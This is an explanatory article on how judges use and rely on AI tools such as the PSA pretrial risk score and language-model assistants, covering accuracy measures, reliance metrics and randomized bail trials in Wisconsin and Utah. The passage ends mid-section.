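# Trust and collaboration between judges and AI systems in court decisions

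## How AI tools enter a judge's decision

Judges in many courts now have the output of a computer program to consider when they decide a case. The program may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or it may summarise the evidence in a contract dispute. The judge still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Lawyers, economists, statisticians and psychologists have studied this arrangement, mostly in American criminal courts, to find out when judges should follow such a program and when they would decide better on their own.

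Judges use two kinds of AI tools, risk scores and language-model assistants. A risk score is a number or category that predicts an event such as rearrest or a missed court date; American courts use such scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. A language-model assistant uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to search, summarise, analyse or draft text for the judge. The label "AI" suits the assistants better than the scores. The best-studied pretrial score is a short table of points, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, finds that most risk scores in use rely on older statistical methods and very few on machine learning.

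### A bail decision in Utah

When a police officer arrests someone without a warrant, a judge must soon check that the officer had good enough grounds. In Utah, the same judge also decides then on what terms the person may go free until trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in four Utah counties and describes the information the judge has. There is no hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer speaks. The judge logs into an online system and reads the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always by the arresting officer. The judge may also search criminal records online. In randomly chosen cases, the experiment added to the file a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people awaiting trial.

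The judge then releases the defendant on a promise to return, sets a low or high cash bail, or orders remand, which means jail with no chance to post bail.

The tool contributes only once, before the judge starts reading, and always in the same form. The printout lists three scores, the nine facts behind them, the events in the person's record that produced those facts, and a recommendation. Because the inputs are on the page, a judge can catch a wrong one, such as a missed hearing that is dated last year but happened five years ago. The judge still weighs the officer's account and chooses the outcome.

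### Nine facts, three scores and a local rule

The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded the PSA's development, which drew on about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. Dozens of American jurisdictions now give it to judges. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes guidance for these courts, explains the method in *How the PSA Works*. The nine factors are the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. None of these requires an interview with the defendant. In most places, staff look up the facts in local databases, according to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*. Software calculates the scores because APPR's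 *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand.

Each of the three scores draws on a different subset of the factors, with its own points. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, print the full scheme:

| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
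| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent, and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
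| Older missed court date | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The software converts each of the first two totals to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. The third becomes a yes-or-no violence flag, which turns to yes at four points.

Suppose a 21-year-old is arrested for shoplifting and has another case pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. The points for the risk of missing court are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which gives a score of 4. The points for the risk of a new arrest are 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which gives a score of 5. The violence total is 2, so there is no flag. If the arrest had been for an assault that the county counts as violent, the violence total would have been 4, which would have raised the flag without changing the other two scores.

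Each jurisdiction writes its own rule for what a judge should do with these numbers. APPR calls this rule a Release Conditions Matrix, and Utah calls it a Decision Making Framework. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the rule has a grid that matches the two six-point scores to a level of release, and a table that lists the conditions for each level. In Multnomah County, the levels range from release with no reporting to a weekly telephone call and perhaps one visit a month.

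Local officials decide what goes in the matrix, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in neighbouring counties. The decisions it covers also vary. APPR excludes detention, so its matrix applies only once the judge has decided to release. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* also tells courts to leave out money bail, though it acknowledges that many sites include it, and Utah's recommendations cover bail. Someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions add an instruction to impose stricter conditions in such cases. Utah Courts publish a rule of this kind for Davis County, one of the four counties in the experiment.

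The recommendation on the printout therefore combines a statistical prediction with a local policy. A judge who departs from it may doubt the prediction, or may accept the prediction but reject the policy. Research papers often use "the PSA" to mean both, which hides the difference between them.

The other tool often mentioned is COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal history, substance use, family, work, education and living situation. Its maker keeps the specific factors secret (R Street Institute, 2023).

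### How accurate the scores are

Simple accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, is a poor guide here. If fewer than 5% of defendants are rearrested, a tool that predicts "no rearrest" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time and useless. Researchers mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. Pick at random one person who went on to miss court and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the first had the higher score, with ties counting as half:

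AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of the person who missed court and S₀ is the score of the person who appeared. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS.

Results for the PSA alone vary by place, outcome and type of charge. Lovins and Magnuson followed 7,077 people assessed in Multnomah County from June 2023 and found an AUC of 0.633 for missed court dates. The AUC was 0.631 for people facing misdemeanor charges and 0.587 for those facing felony charges, a value they class as weak evidence of prediction. Felony cases last longer and have more hearings to miss, which may explain the lower value, but their data could not confirm this. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, a 2021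 study of felony cases by Ferguson and colleagues found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new arrests but only 0.57 for violent arrests. Severson and Ferguson tested the PSA there again in 2024, using data up to June 2023, and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 for the three outcomes. The violence flag has performed poorly in enough places that Multnomah County leaves it off the report judges receive, though the county still calculates it.

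An AUC measures how well scores rank people, not how often people with a given score fail to appear, which varies from place to place. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts. Among people with the lowest score for missed court dates, 90% appeared in court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. In Multnomah County, Oregon, where the data also included misdemeanors, the corresponding figures were 85.5% and 56.8%. The scores separate people by a useful margin, but most people in Multnomah County with the highest score, a 6, still appeared. A judge there who read a 6 as "this person will not come back" would be wrong more often than right. The New Mexico study also excluded anyone who stayed in custody throughout, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have come to court.

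### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

Scores this modest can still help a judge, provided that the judge's errors differ from the tool's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple model of why they might. Call the outcome Y, for instance whether the defendant is rearrested. The tool works from recorded facts X, such as age and past convictions, and its prediction is

Ŷ_M = f(X).

The judge has X as well, and also U, facts about the case that no database holds; their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. But the judge is exposed to noise too, written ε: fatigue, the defendant's demeanour, anything that catches the attention and says little about the future. The judge's prediction is

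Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε).

The judge can correct the tool where U is informative, and the tool can correct the judge where ε has affected the decision or the judge weighs the same X differently from day to day. People also tend to use less of X than they believe. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule of thumb with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

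In practice, U and ε are hard to tell apart. Remorse counts as information (U) in this model and demeanour as noise (ε), but in a courtroom the judge learns of remorse largely through demeanour. A judge who departs from a score because "something about him worried me" may have picked up a real signal or a distraction, and will feel much the same in either case. Whether judges' departures from scores improve decisions therefore has to be measured, since it cannot be worked out from the model alone.

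The amount of information in U depends on the procedure. The Utah judge never meets the defendant, so U contains only what the officer's statement and the record search reveal beyond the nine facts. Which information belongs in X and which in U also depends on the tool. The PSA has no place to enter the officer's statement, but a language model can process the text directly. Imai and colleagues used one to turn the statements into data for their analysis.

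A judge's decision involves more than predicting risk. A sentencing judge also considers deterrence and just punishment, and so may impose a long sentence on someone who poses little risk.

### A civil judgment with a language-model assistant

A judge can use AI tools at several stages of a civil case. Suppose a manufacturer sues a supplier in an English court over late deliveries. The stages in this example follow the list of judicial tasks in *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025). The researchers drew up the list in three focus groups with 12 serving UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court.

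In a contract dispute, a judge may have several thousand pages of contracts and emails to read before the hearing. An AI assistant could summarize them and prepare a chronology. It could also transcribe the hearing. Afterwards, the judge must decide whose account of a disputed phone call to believe, and then what the contract required. Here the assistant could list earlier cases or even suggest an answer. When the judge writes the judgment, it could draft the background section and proofread the rest. After the ruling is released, it could produce a version for the public.

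The judges in the focus groups differed on which parts of a decision they would hand to AI. They would keep fact-finding at first instance for themselves, because it can depend on who is telling the truth. On appeal the facts are already settled, and one judge would gladly hand over the tedious work of setting them out. Several Supreme Court judges write every word of their judgments and saw little use for a drafting tool. The judges also wanted a human being to decide whether someone goes to prison or loses their children, and one suggested that people might want this as a matter of principle even if a machine did it better. They thought a cheap automated decision would be tolerable for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car.

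The judges in the study did not all agree on what AI should do. One wanted software to write the three quarters of a judgment that recites facts, statutes and arguments. Another was sure of saving a tenth of the working day if a program summarised the paperwork and suggested the right answer. Suggesting an answer comes close to the evaluation that other judges in the study said no machine could perform. The study included only twelve judges, eleven of them from the High Court or above, so it cannot show how common any of these views is among British judges. Only one judge came from the county court, where case volumes are far higher and drafting help might matter most.

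Unreliability held them back in practice. Several had tested a chatbot on cases they knew well. One described an answer that invented citations and reported the opposite of what the leading case had decided, in language plainly borrowed from the judgment. Such an error is harder to spot than a wrong entry on a PSA printout, which has only nine inputs, because fully checking a summary of several thousand pages requires reading them all.

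### How much judges use AI now

The best figures on American judges' use of language-model assistants come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in their study population. It listed twelve tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and the AI features of the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They used the legal products more than the general chatbots.

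Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30.0% of judges, followed by document review at 15.5%. The figure for research was higher, at 39.8%, for others in the judge's chambers, such as law clerks. A judge who never uses an AI tool may therefore still read a memo that a clerk used one to start.

Random sampling kept AI enthusiasts from being deliberately selected, but the response rate was 22.3%, and enthusiasts or sceptics may have been more likely to reply. The share of the whole sample that had ever used a listed tool could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used one, to 91%, if all of them had. The true share is probably far from both figures, but the range can't be narrowed using the survey alone. Only six appeal judges replied.

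### Trust and reliance

The survey measures use, which reveals little about how a tool affected a decision, because a judge who runs a query and discards the answer still counts as a user. Trust and reliance matter more. Trust is an attitude, defined as how far a judge expects a tool's output to be right, and reliance is behaviour, defined as whether the judge's decision follows that output.

Judges' use of an AI tool often does not match their trust in it. A judge may think highly of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and still set stricter terms than it recommends because the charge is serious, which is called an override. Another judge with a heavy caseload may think little of the score but follow it because departing from it takes thought. Asking judges how they feel about a tool will therefore not show how they use it. Agreement with the tool does not prove influence either, since a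 judge may have reached the same result without it. Influence can only be established by comparison with decisions made without the tool.

Courts should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the tool is in the kind of case at hand. Based on the Oregon figures, a judge should trust the missed-court score somewhat in misdemeanor cases and much less in felony cases.

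## How to measure whether a judge's reliance is justified

To find out whether a judge was right to rely on a tool, a researcher would ideally know what the judge would have decided alone, what the tool recommended, and which of the two was correct. Courts keep the tool's recommendation but seldom record what the judge thought before seeing it, and in many cases nobody ever learns which was correct. The available measures differ mainly in how they handle this missing information.

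### Calibrated trust

The idea of calibrated trust, or trust that matches how reliable a tool is, comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, describes cases where trust and reliability didn't match. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

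A judge's trust can be right on average and still be wrong in most cases. Lee and See therefore add two further requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. A judge who places the same moderate trust in every risk score, whatever the charge, has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A judge may have good reason to trust a language-model assistant's transcript of a hearing but little reason to trust its account of the leading case. The judge may also need to reassess both when the supplier updates the model.

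Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but the answers predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. According to Lee and See, workload and self-confidence also influence what people do.

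### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

The easiest thing to count is how often the judge follows the tool, but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how little this number reveals. Suppose a tool is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person follows it in seven, an agreement rate of 70%. If those are the seven in which it is right, all ten decisions are correct. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and rejects three of the right ones, only four decisions are correct.

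Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad lands in between. Write A for the share of recommendations the person follows and T for the share that are right. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = A × T + (1 − A) × (1 − T).

With both at 70%, this gives 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. The person would have got 70% by following the tool every time.

A high override rate is more informative than a high agreement rate, at least when the tool is known to be good. If a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, at most ten overrides can be correct. A judge who overrides it 21 times must therefore be wrong in at least 11 of those cases, and will be less accurate than the tool. A high agreement rate does not support a similar conclusion, because the judge may have checked the tool's output carefully or not at all.

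### Two ratios, one for each kind of mistake

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get further by having people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then set aside every case in which the first decision and the advice were the same, because such cases cannot show whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

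relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the tool was right and the first view wrong

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases where the tool was wrong and the first view right

A low value of the first ratio indicates underreliance, and a low value of the second indicates overreliance.

Consider a judge who decides 100 yes-or-no cases in this way, and who keeps the first view whenever the tool agrees with it.

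| Before the judge sees the advice | Cases | After the judge sees the advice | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 45 | Keeps the view | 45 |
| Only the tool is right | 25 | Switches in 20 | 20 |
| Only the judge is right | 15 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Neither is right | 15 | Keeps the view | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 71 |

Relative AI reliance is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 and relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4, so the judge accepts most good advice but also gives way to most bad advice. The tool helps a good deal, since the judge would have been right in 60 cases alone and was right in 71 with it. But following the tool's recommendation every time would have produced 70 correct decisions, only one fewer. Perfect reliance would have produced 85, and no more, because the judge and the tool made the same mistake in the other 15 cases.

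This judge ends up agreeing with the tool in 89 cases. A second judge with the same first views could switch to the tool's answer in all 25 cases where only the tool is right, and in four of the 15 where only the judge's first view is right. That judge would also agree with the tool in 89 cases, and would be right in 81. A third judge with the same first views could switch in 14 of the 25 and in all 15 of the others. That judge would also agree with the tool in 89 cases, but would be right in 59, which is fewer than without the tool.

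The two ratios have to be read together. A judge who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second, and the 0.7 will look like good judgement. The ratios add up to about 1 for any judge who switches at random, however often. The judge in the table scores 1.2 in total, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

The same check casts doubt on a conclusion Schemmer and colleagues drew from their own experiment. They asked 200 people online to say whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. They chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, the ratios were 0.30 and 0.72, and the researchers took the second as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched about as often when switching was correct (30%) as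 when it was a mistake (28%), so they may simply have disliked changing their minds. When the system also highlighted the words behind its advice, the figures were 39% and 31%, a somewhat wider gap.

Some studies combine the two ratios into a single score, which can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably improve participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong. The score can rise just because people follow the tool more often. In the example above, a judge who switched at random in half of the 40 disagreements would decide 20 correctly on average. Switching at random in 80% would raise that average to 23, because the tool is right in more of the disagreements than the judge is.

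How high the ratios should be depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the tool outperforms both the person alone and the tool alone. The judge in the table meets this standard, deciding 71 of 100 cases correctly with the tool, compared with 60 for the judge alone and 70 for the tool alone. But the one-case margin over the tool could easily be luck. Schemmer and colleagues' own participants did not meet the standard, because their accuracy stayed about the same after they received advice.

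Courts would find these ratios hard to collect. Judges would have to commit to a decision before seeing the score, which takes time and may change the result, because people tend to stay close to a first guess. There is also little evidence about professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject, of which 20 used novices and 20 used a first and a second decision.

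Language-model assistants fit the scheme less well than risk scores do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most of this research developed around tools that predict a label, which a person accepts or rejects. But a judge can adopt the chronology in a 20-page memo, rewrite its account of the law and ignore its conclusion. The cases that Schemmer and colleagues set aside also matter more with these assistants. A judge who already favours the claimant may receive a memo that reaches the same conclusion for a bad reason, and put that reason into the judgment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people scrutinised reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion.

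### Selective labels

Both ratios also require knowing the correct answer in each case. Researchers have it for hotel reviews, but in bail cases they can learn it only if the judge releases the defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a known answer, or label.

Later events can show whether an override was wise only when the judge releases someone the tool recommended detaining. If the judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, nothing that happens afterward can show that the detention was unnecessary. A court that reviews overrides by their outcomes will therefore find mistakes only among the releases.

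Comparing how often released defendants offend does not solve the problem either. A judge who releases only the ten safest defendants in a hundred will score very well, even if many of the other ninety are harmless and in jail.

### Comparing error rates without knowing them

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way around this for one important question, whether judges make fewer mistakes with advice than without it. Their method requires an experiment in which the judge sees the tool's output only in randomly chosen cases. They ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise. The derivation is easier to follow if we call these choices "detain" and "release".

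Every defendant falls into one of four categories, and each category makes up some share of the cases in a group:

- a: released, and offends
- b: released, and does not offend
- c: detained, and would have offended if released
- d: detained, and would not have offended if released

The judge is wrong in the first and last categories, so the error rate is a + d. Court records show a, b and how many people the judge detained (c + d), but not c or d separately. Neither group's error rate can therefore be calculated.

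Now let the subscript 1 mark the group with advice and 0 the group without. The share of defendants who would offend if released is a + c, and the rest, b + d, would not. Defendants had these tendencies before anyone decided whether to show the judge a score. Since chance alone sorted the cases, the shares are the same in both groups, apart from random variation:

b₁ + d₁ = b₀ + d₀

Moving the terms around gives

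d₁ − d₀ = b₀ − b₁.

In words, if advice leads to the release of 30 more harmless people, it must also lead to the detention of 30 fewer. The left side contains only quantities that nobody can see, and the right side only quantities in the court's records. The difference in error rates is

(a₁ + d₁) − (a₀ + d₀) = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀).

Everything on the right concerns released defendants. The unknown share who would offend if released has cancelled out.

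The following counts are invented, with 1,000 cases in each group.

| Invented counts | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, offended | 140 | 130 |
| Released, did not offend | 560 | 590 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

The difference is (130 − 140) − (590 − 560) = −40, so judges made 40 fewer mistakes per thousand cases with advice. This result doesn't depend on the unknown share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose there were 800 such people in each group. Judges without advice then detained 240 of them and made 380 mistakes in all, while judges with advice detained 210 and made 340. If there were only 600, the totals are 180 and 140, which also differ by 40. The experiment cannot show which totals are correct.

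The rate of offending among released people can mislead. Suppose, in another invented example, that advice makes judges much stricter, so that they release only 500 people, of whom 75 offend and 425 do not. The rate falls from 20% to 15%, which a court might report as a success. But the formula gives (75 − 140) − (425 − 560) = +70, which means judges make 70 more mistakes per thousand. They prevent 65 bad releases but detain 135 more people who would not have offended.

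Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how the two mistakes compare. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the user set a weight, w, for a needless detention relative to the release of someone who offends:

difference in weighted errors = (a₁ − a₀) − w × (b₁ − b₀)

In the strict court this is −65 + 135w, which is zero when w is about 0.48. People should welcome the advice if they think a needless detention is less than about half as bad as a release that goes wrong, and oppose it if they think it is worse than that. We can't determine the right weight from the data.

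The method also needs many cases. In the first invented example, the drop of four percentage points has a margin of error of about six points either way, so even 2,000 cases could not rule out that the advice made judges slightly worse.

The result depends on several assumptions. Cases must be assigned to the two groups at random, or in a way that is as good as random once researchers account for the recorded facts of each case. If clerks attached the score mainly to difficult cases, the two groups would contain different kinds of people, and the quantities that should cancel when the groups are compared would not. Every case must also have had some chance of landing in either group.

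The second assumption is that advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. It would fail if a judge told a defendant that the system predicted he would miss court, and he turned up to prove it wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues relied on defendants not knowing whether the judge had a score.

They also assumed that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. That is harder to guarantee, since a judge who sees the score in half of all cases may start to decide the other half as the score would suggest. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the experiment would understate the effect of advice. The researchers analysed only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

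Even when all of this holds, the calculation compares one way of running a court with another, so it cannot show whether a judge was right to follow the tool in a particular case. It also counts a detention as correct whenever the person would have offended after release, even if cash bail did nothing to prevent the offence.

The experiment measures less precisely how the tool would perform without a judge. In 89 of the 943 Dane County cases without advice, the judge imposed cash bail where the score's recommendation was release. The tool may have been right in all 89 or in none, and that alone leaves a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference between the tool's error rate and the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using the cases with advice, in which the judge released some similar defendants and their behaviour was recorded.

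### When no outcome can show who was right

Whether a defendant would miss a court date if released has a factual answer, even if the defendant is detained and no one can observe it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi contrast such outcomes with the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award, which are inherently hard to measure. For example, no later event will show that a judge read a contract clause correctly. Courts and researchers therefore have to use substitute measures, all of which are incomplete.

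The most obvious substitute is to compare how often appeal judges overturn decisions made with an assistant and decisions made without one. But losing parties appeal only when they think it is worth the money, which creates a selection problem much like the one in bail. A language model might also make a wrong judgment so persuasive that the loser doesn't appeal, and the tool would then appear to have improved decisions. Appeal courts also commonly defer to the trial judge on the facts and, within reasonable limits, on the size of an award, so a judgment that survives appeal may be a poor decision even if it contains no serious legal error.

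Panels of experts avoid the wait for an appeal and can cover cases that nobody appeals. Several experienced lawyers could read the same file and give their own answers without seeing the tool's output. Suppose five of them assess damages for the same injury at figures between £20,000 and £60,000. If the tool suggests £400,000, the panel has exposed an error. If it suggests £40,000, the panel has shown only that the figure is reasonable, since £25,000 would also fall within the range. Experts who trained in the same tradition may also make the same mistake. A panel that reads only the file never hears the witnesses, so it is a weak check on decisions that depend on who was telling the truth.

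Consistency is relatively easy to measure because it needs no outside authority. A researcher can give the tool the same file twice, or change the parties' names, and see whether the answer changes. A judge has little reason to rely on a tool that suggests £30,000 on Monday and £50,000 on Tuesday for the same injury. But passing this test does not show that a tool is accurate, since one that always suggests half of what claimants ought to receive would also pass.

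In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) build on this with a more elaborate test of how far the circumstances of a question can change before a language model's recommendation changes too. They call the range over which a recommendation has support its warrant and estimate it with four sets of tests. The method applies to choices between two options. For example, a judge might ask whether a manufacturer may end its contract with a supplier that keeps delivering late.

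| Test | Example in the delivery dispute | Category if the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Same wording, asked again | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | List the two options in the opposite order | No warrant |
| Make the circumstances more specific | Add that the manufacturer had accepted earlier late deliveries | Conditional warrant |
| Move to a broader or related situation | Ask about a contract for services | Basic warrant |

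A judge has strong grounds for relying on a recommendation that passes all four tests. The third test is probably the most useful to a judge. If the recommendation changes when the manufacturer has accepted late deliveries before, the judge knows to check the file for that fact before relying on the recommendation.

Vardi and Sedoc's method is meant for questions where the truth is unavailable, so they looked for indirect support for its categories. Independent raters matched 23 of 24 sampled variations to the intended kind of test. On 40 questions whose category experts had set or confirmed beforehand, the average result followed the expected order, without reversals, in all six models tested. On a separate set of 100 questions covering 22 topics, recommendations in higher categories drew more agreement among people who answered independently. This held for all seven models compared, and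 the link was statistically significant for six. The categories also carried information that the models' stated confidence did not.

This evidence has the same weakness as an expert panel. Both use agreement among people as the standard, so a shared prejudice would count in a recommendation's favour. The category also depends on the model and on the variations chosen. The researchers have a second language model write the variations, and they deliberately leave open what counts as a "reasonable" one.

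Legal questions add a further difficulty because the right answer often depends on small differences of fact. A good adviser's recommendation should therefore change when a decisive fact changes. A model that did not account for the earlier late deliveries would give the same answer with or without them, and could be placed in a higher category than a model that did.

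## What judges do with risk scores

The best-known evidence in favour of risk scores comes from a simulation in which no judge received any advice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City bail records to train a program to predict which defendants would miss court. The program is more complex than the PSA's table of points, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that, if the program had made the decisions, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, which is the risk New York law told bail judges to consider.

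The program ranks all defendants by predicted risk, and the simulated court releases the safest first until it has released as many as the judges did. The gain comes from jailing some people whom the judges released but the program ranked among the riskiest, and releasing others whom the judges jailed but the program ranked as safe. The researchers used released people with similar records to estimate how the jailed people would have behaved if released.

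They also ran a check that needs no such estimate. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record. The program then selects the riskiest of them for jail until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so the stricter judge faced a similar mix of people and the two crime rates can be compared. The crime rate was lower under the program's selections than under the stricter judge's decisions.

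None of this shows what happens when a judge receives the program's output as advice. Suppose the judge and the program disagree in 30 cases out of 100, and the program is right in 18 of them. Replacing the judge with the program would result in six fewer mistakes. If the judge instead deferred to the program in five of the 30 cases, picked at random, this would on average correct three mistakes and add two, for a net gain of one correct decision. If the judge had been right in all five, the advice would add five mistakes. The benefit therefore depends on how often judges change their minds and in which cases, and researchers can learn that only by observing judges who have the advice.

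### The Wisconsin trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a randomized trial in Dane County, where the alternative to cash bail is a signature bond (release on a signed promise). A random half of the files contained the PSA printout. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the full trial, and the researchers call it an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result. Its main outcome is a new arrest, which occurred in 25% of cases.

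The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) without the printout and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) with it. The judge had not seen the recommendation in the first group, so those matches don't show the judge following advice. The judge and the PSA agreed partly because they used much of the same information. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found that the judge's decisions became harsher as PSA scores rose, whether or not the judge had the scores. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If the judge had assigned the same number of signature bonds and cash bails at random, about 57% of the decisions would still have matched.

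The effect of the advice is the difference between the two rates, 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. The judge followed both kinds of recommendation more often with the printout. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of people given cash bail stayed at about a quarter.

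Showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation did not measurably improve the decisions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in total errors, needless cash bails or releases followed by a new arrest, either overall or when they looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. They also found no evidence that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at deciding when to override it.

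This result reflects how little the decisions changed more than it reflects the quality of the advice. If the advice only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, and three in five of those moves were correct, the error rate would fall by 5.6 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about one percentage point. Even if every move had been correct, the improvement would have fallen within the trial's margin of error of roughly six or seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large benefit, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm.

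In the trial, applying the PSA's recommendation automatically would have produced clearly more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. There was generally no clear difference in the opposite mistake, releasing someone who is then arrested again. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that, with both mistakes counted equally, the PSA did clearly worse than the judge at anticipating missed court dates and new violent arrests. For new arrests of any kind, its total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's among non-white defendants but not in the sample as a whole.

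How much worse the PSA alone looks than the judge depends on how bad a needless cash bail is considered to be. For new arrests, the judge clearly does better if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower weights, the evidence does not show which is better. The PSA alone did not clearly do better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

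Part of the PSA's disadvantage may come from Dane County's local rule, which turns scores into recommendations. The rule recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge imposed it in 25%. A stricter rule will produce more needless cash bail even if the underlying scores rank people as well as the judge does. The comparison might come out differently if the county changed its rule and kept the same scores. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that is now much weaker than the best available. It was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail in every group they examined.

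### The Utah trial

In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests from the four counties where judges decide from paper files and never meet the defendant. Defendants were randomly assigned to have the PSA included in their files or not, and they kept that assignment for any later arrest. The researchers simplified the recommendation to a yes or no on release without cash bail.

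Judges without the PSA released the defendant, as it would have recommended, in 13.3% of all cases. In 52.7% they imposed cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release, and in 5.0% they released someone for whom it would have recommended something stricter. In the remaining 29.0%, both the decision and the recommendation were stricter than release, so the two agreed in 42.3% of cases. By the same calculation, judges who had the PSA agreed with it in 48.3% of cases. The table shows these figures alongside those from Wisconsin, all as shares of the cases in each group.

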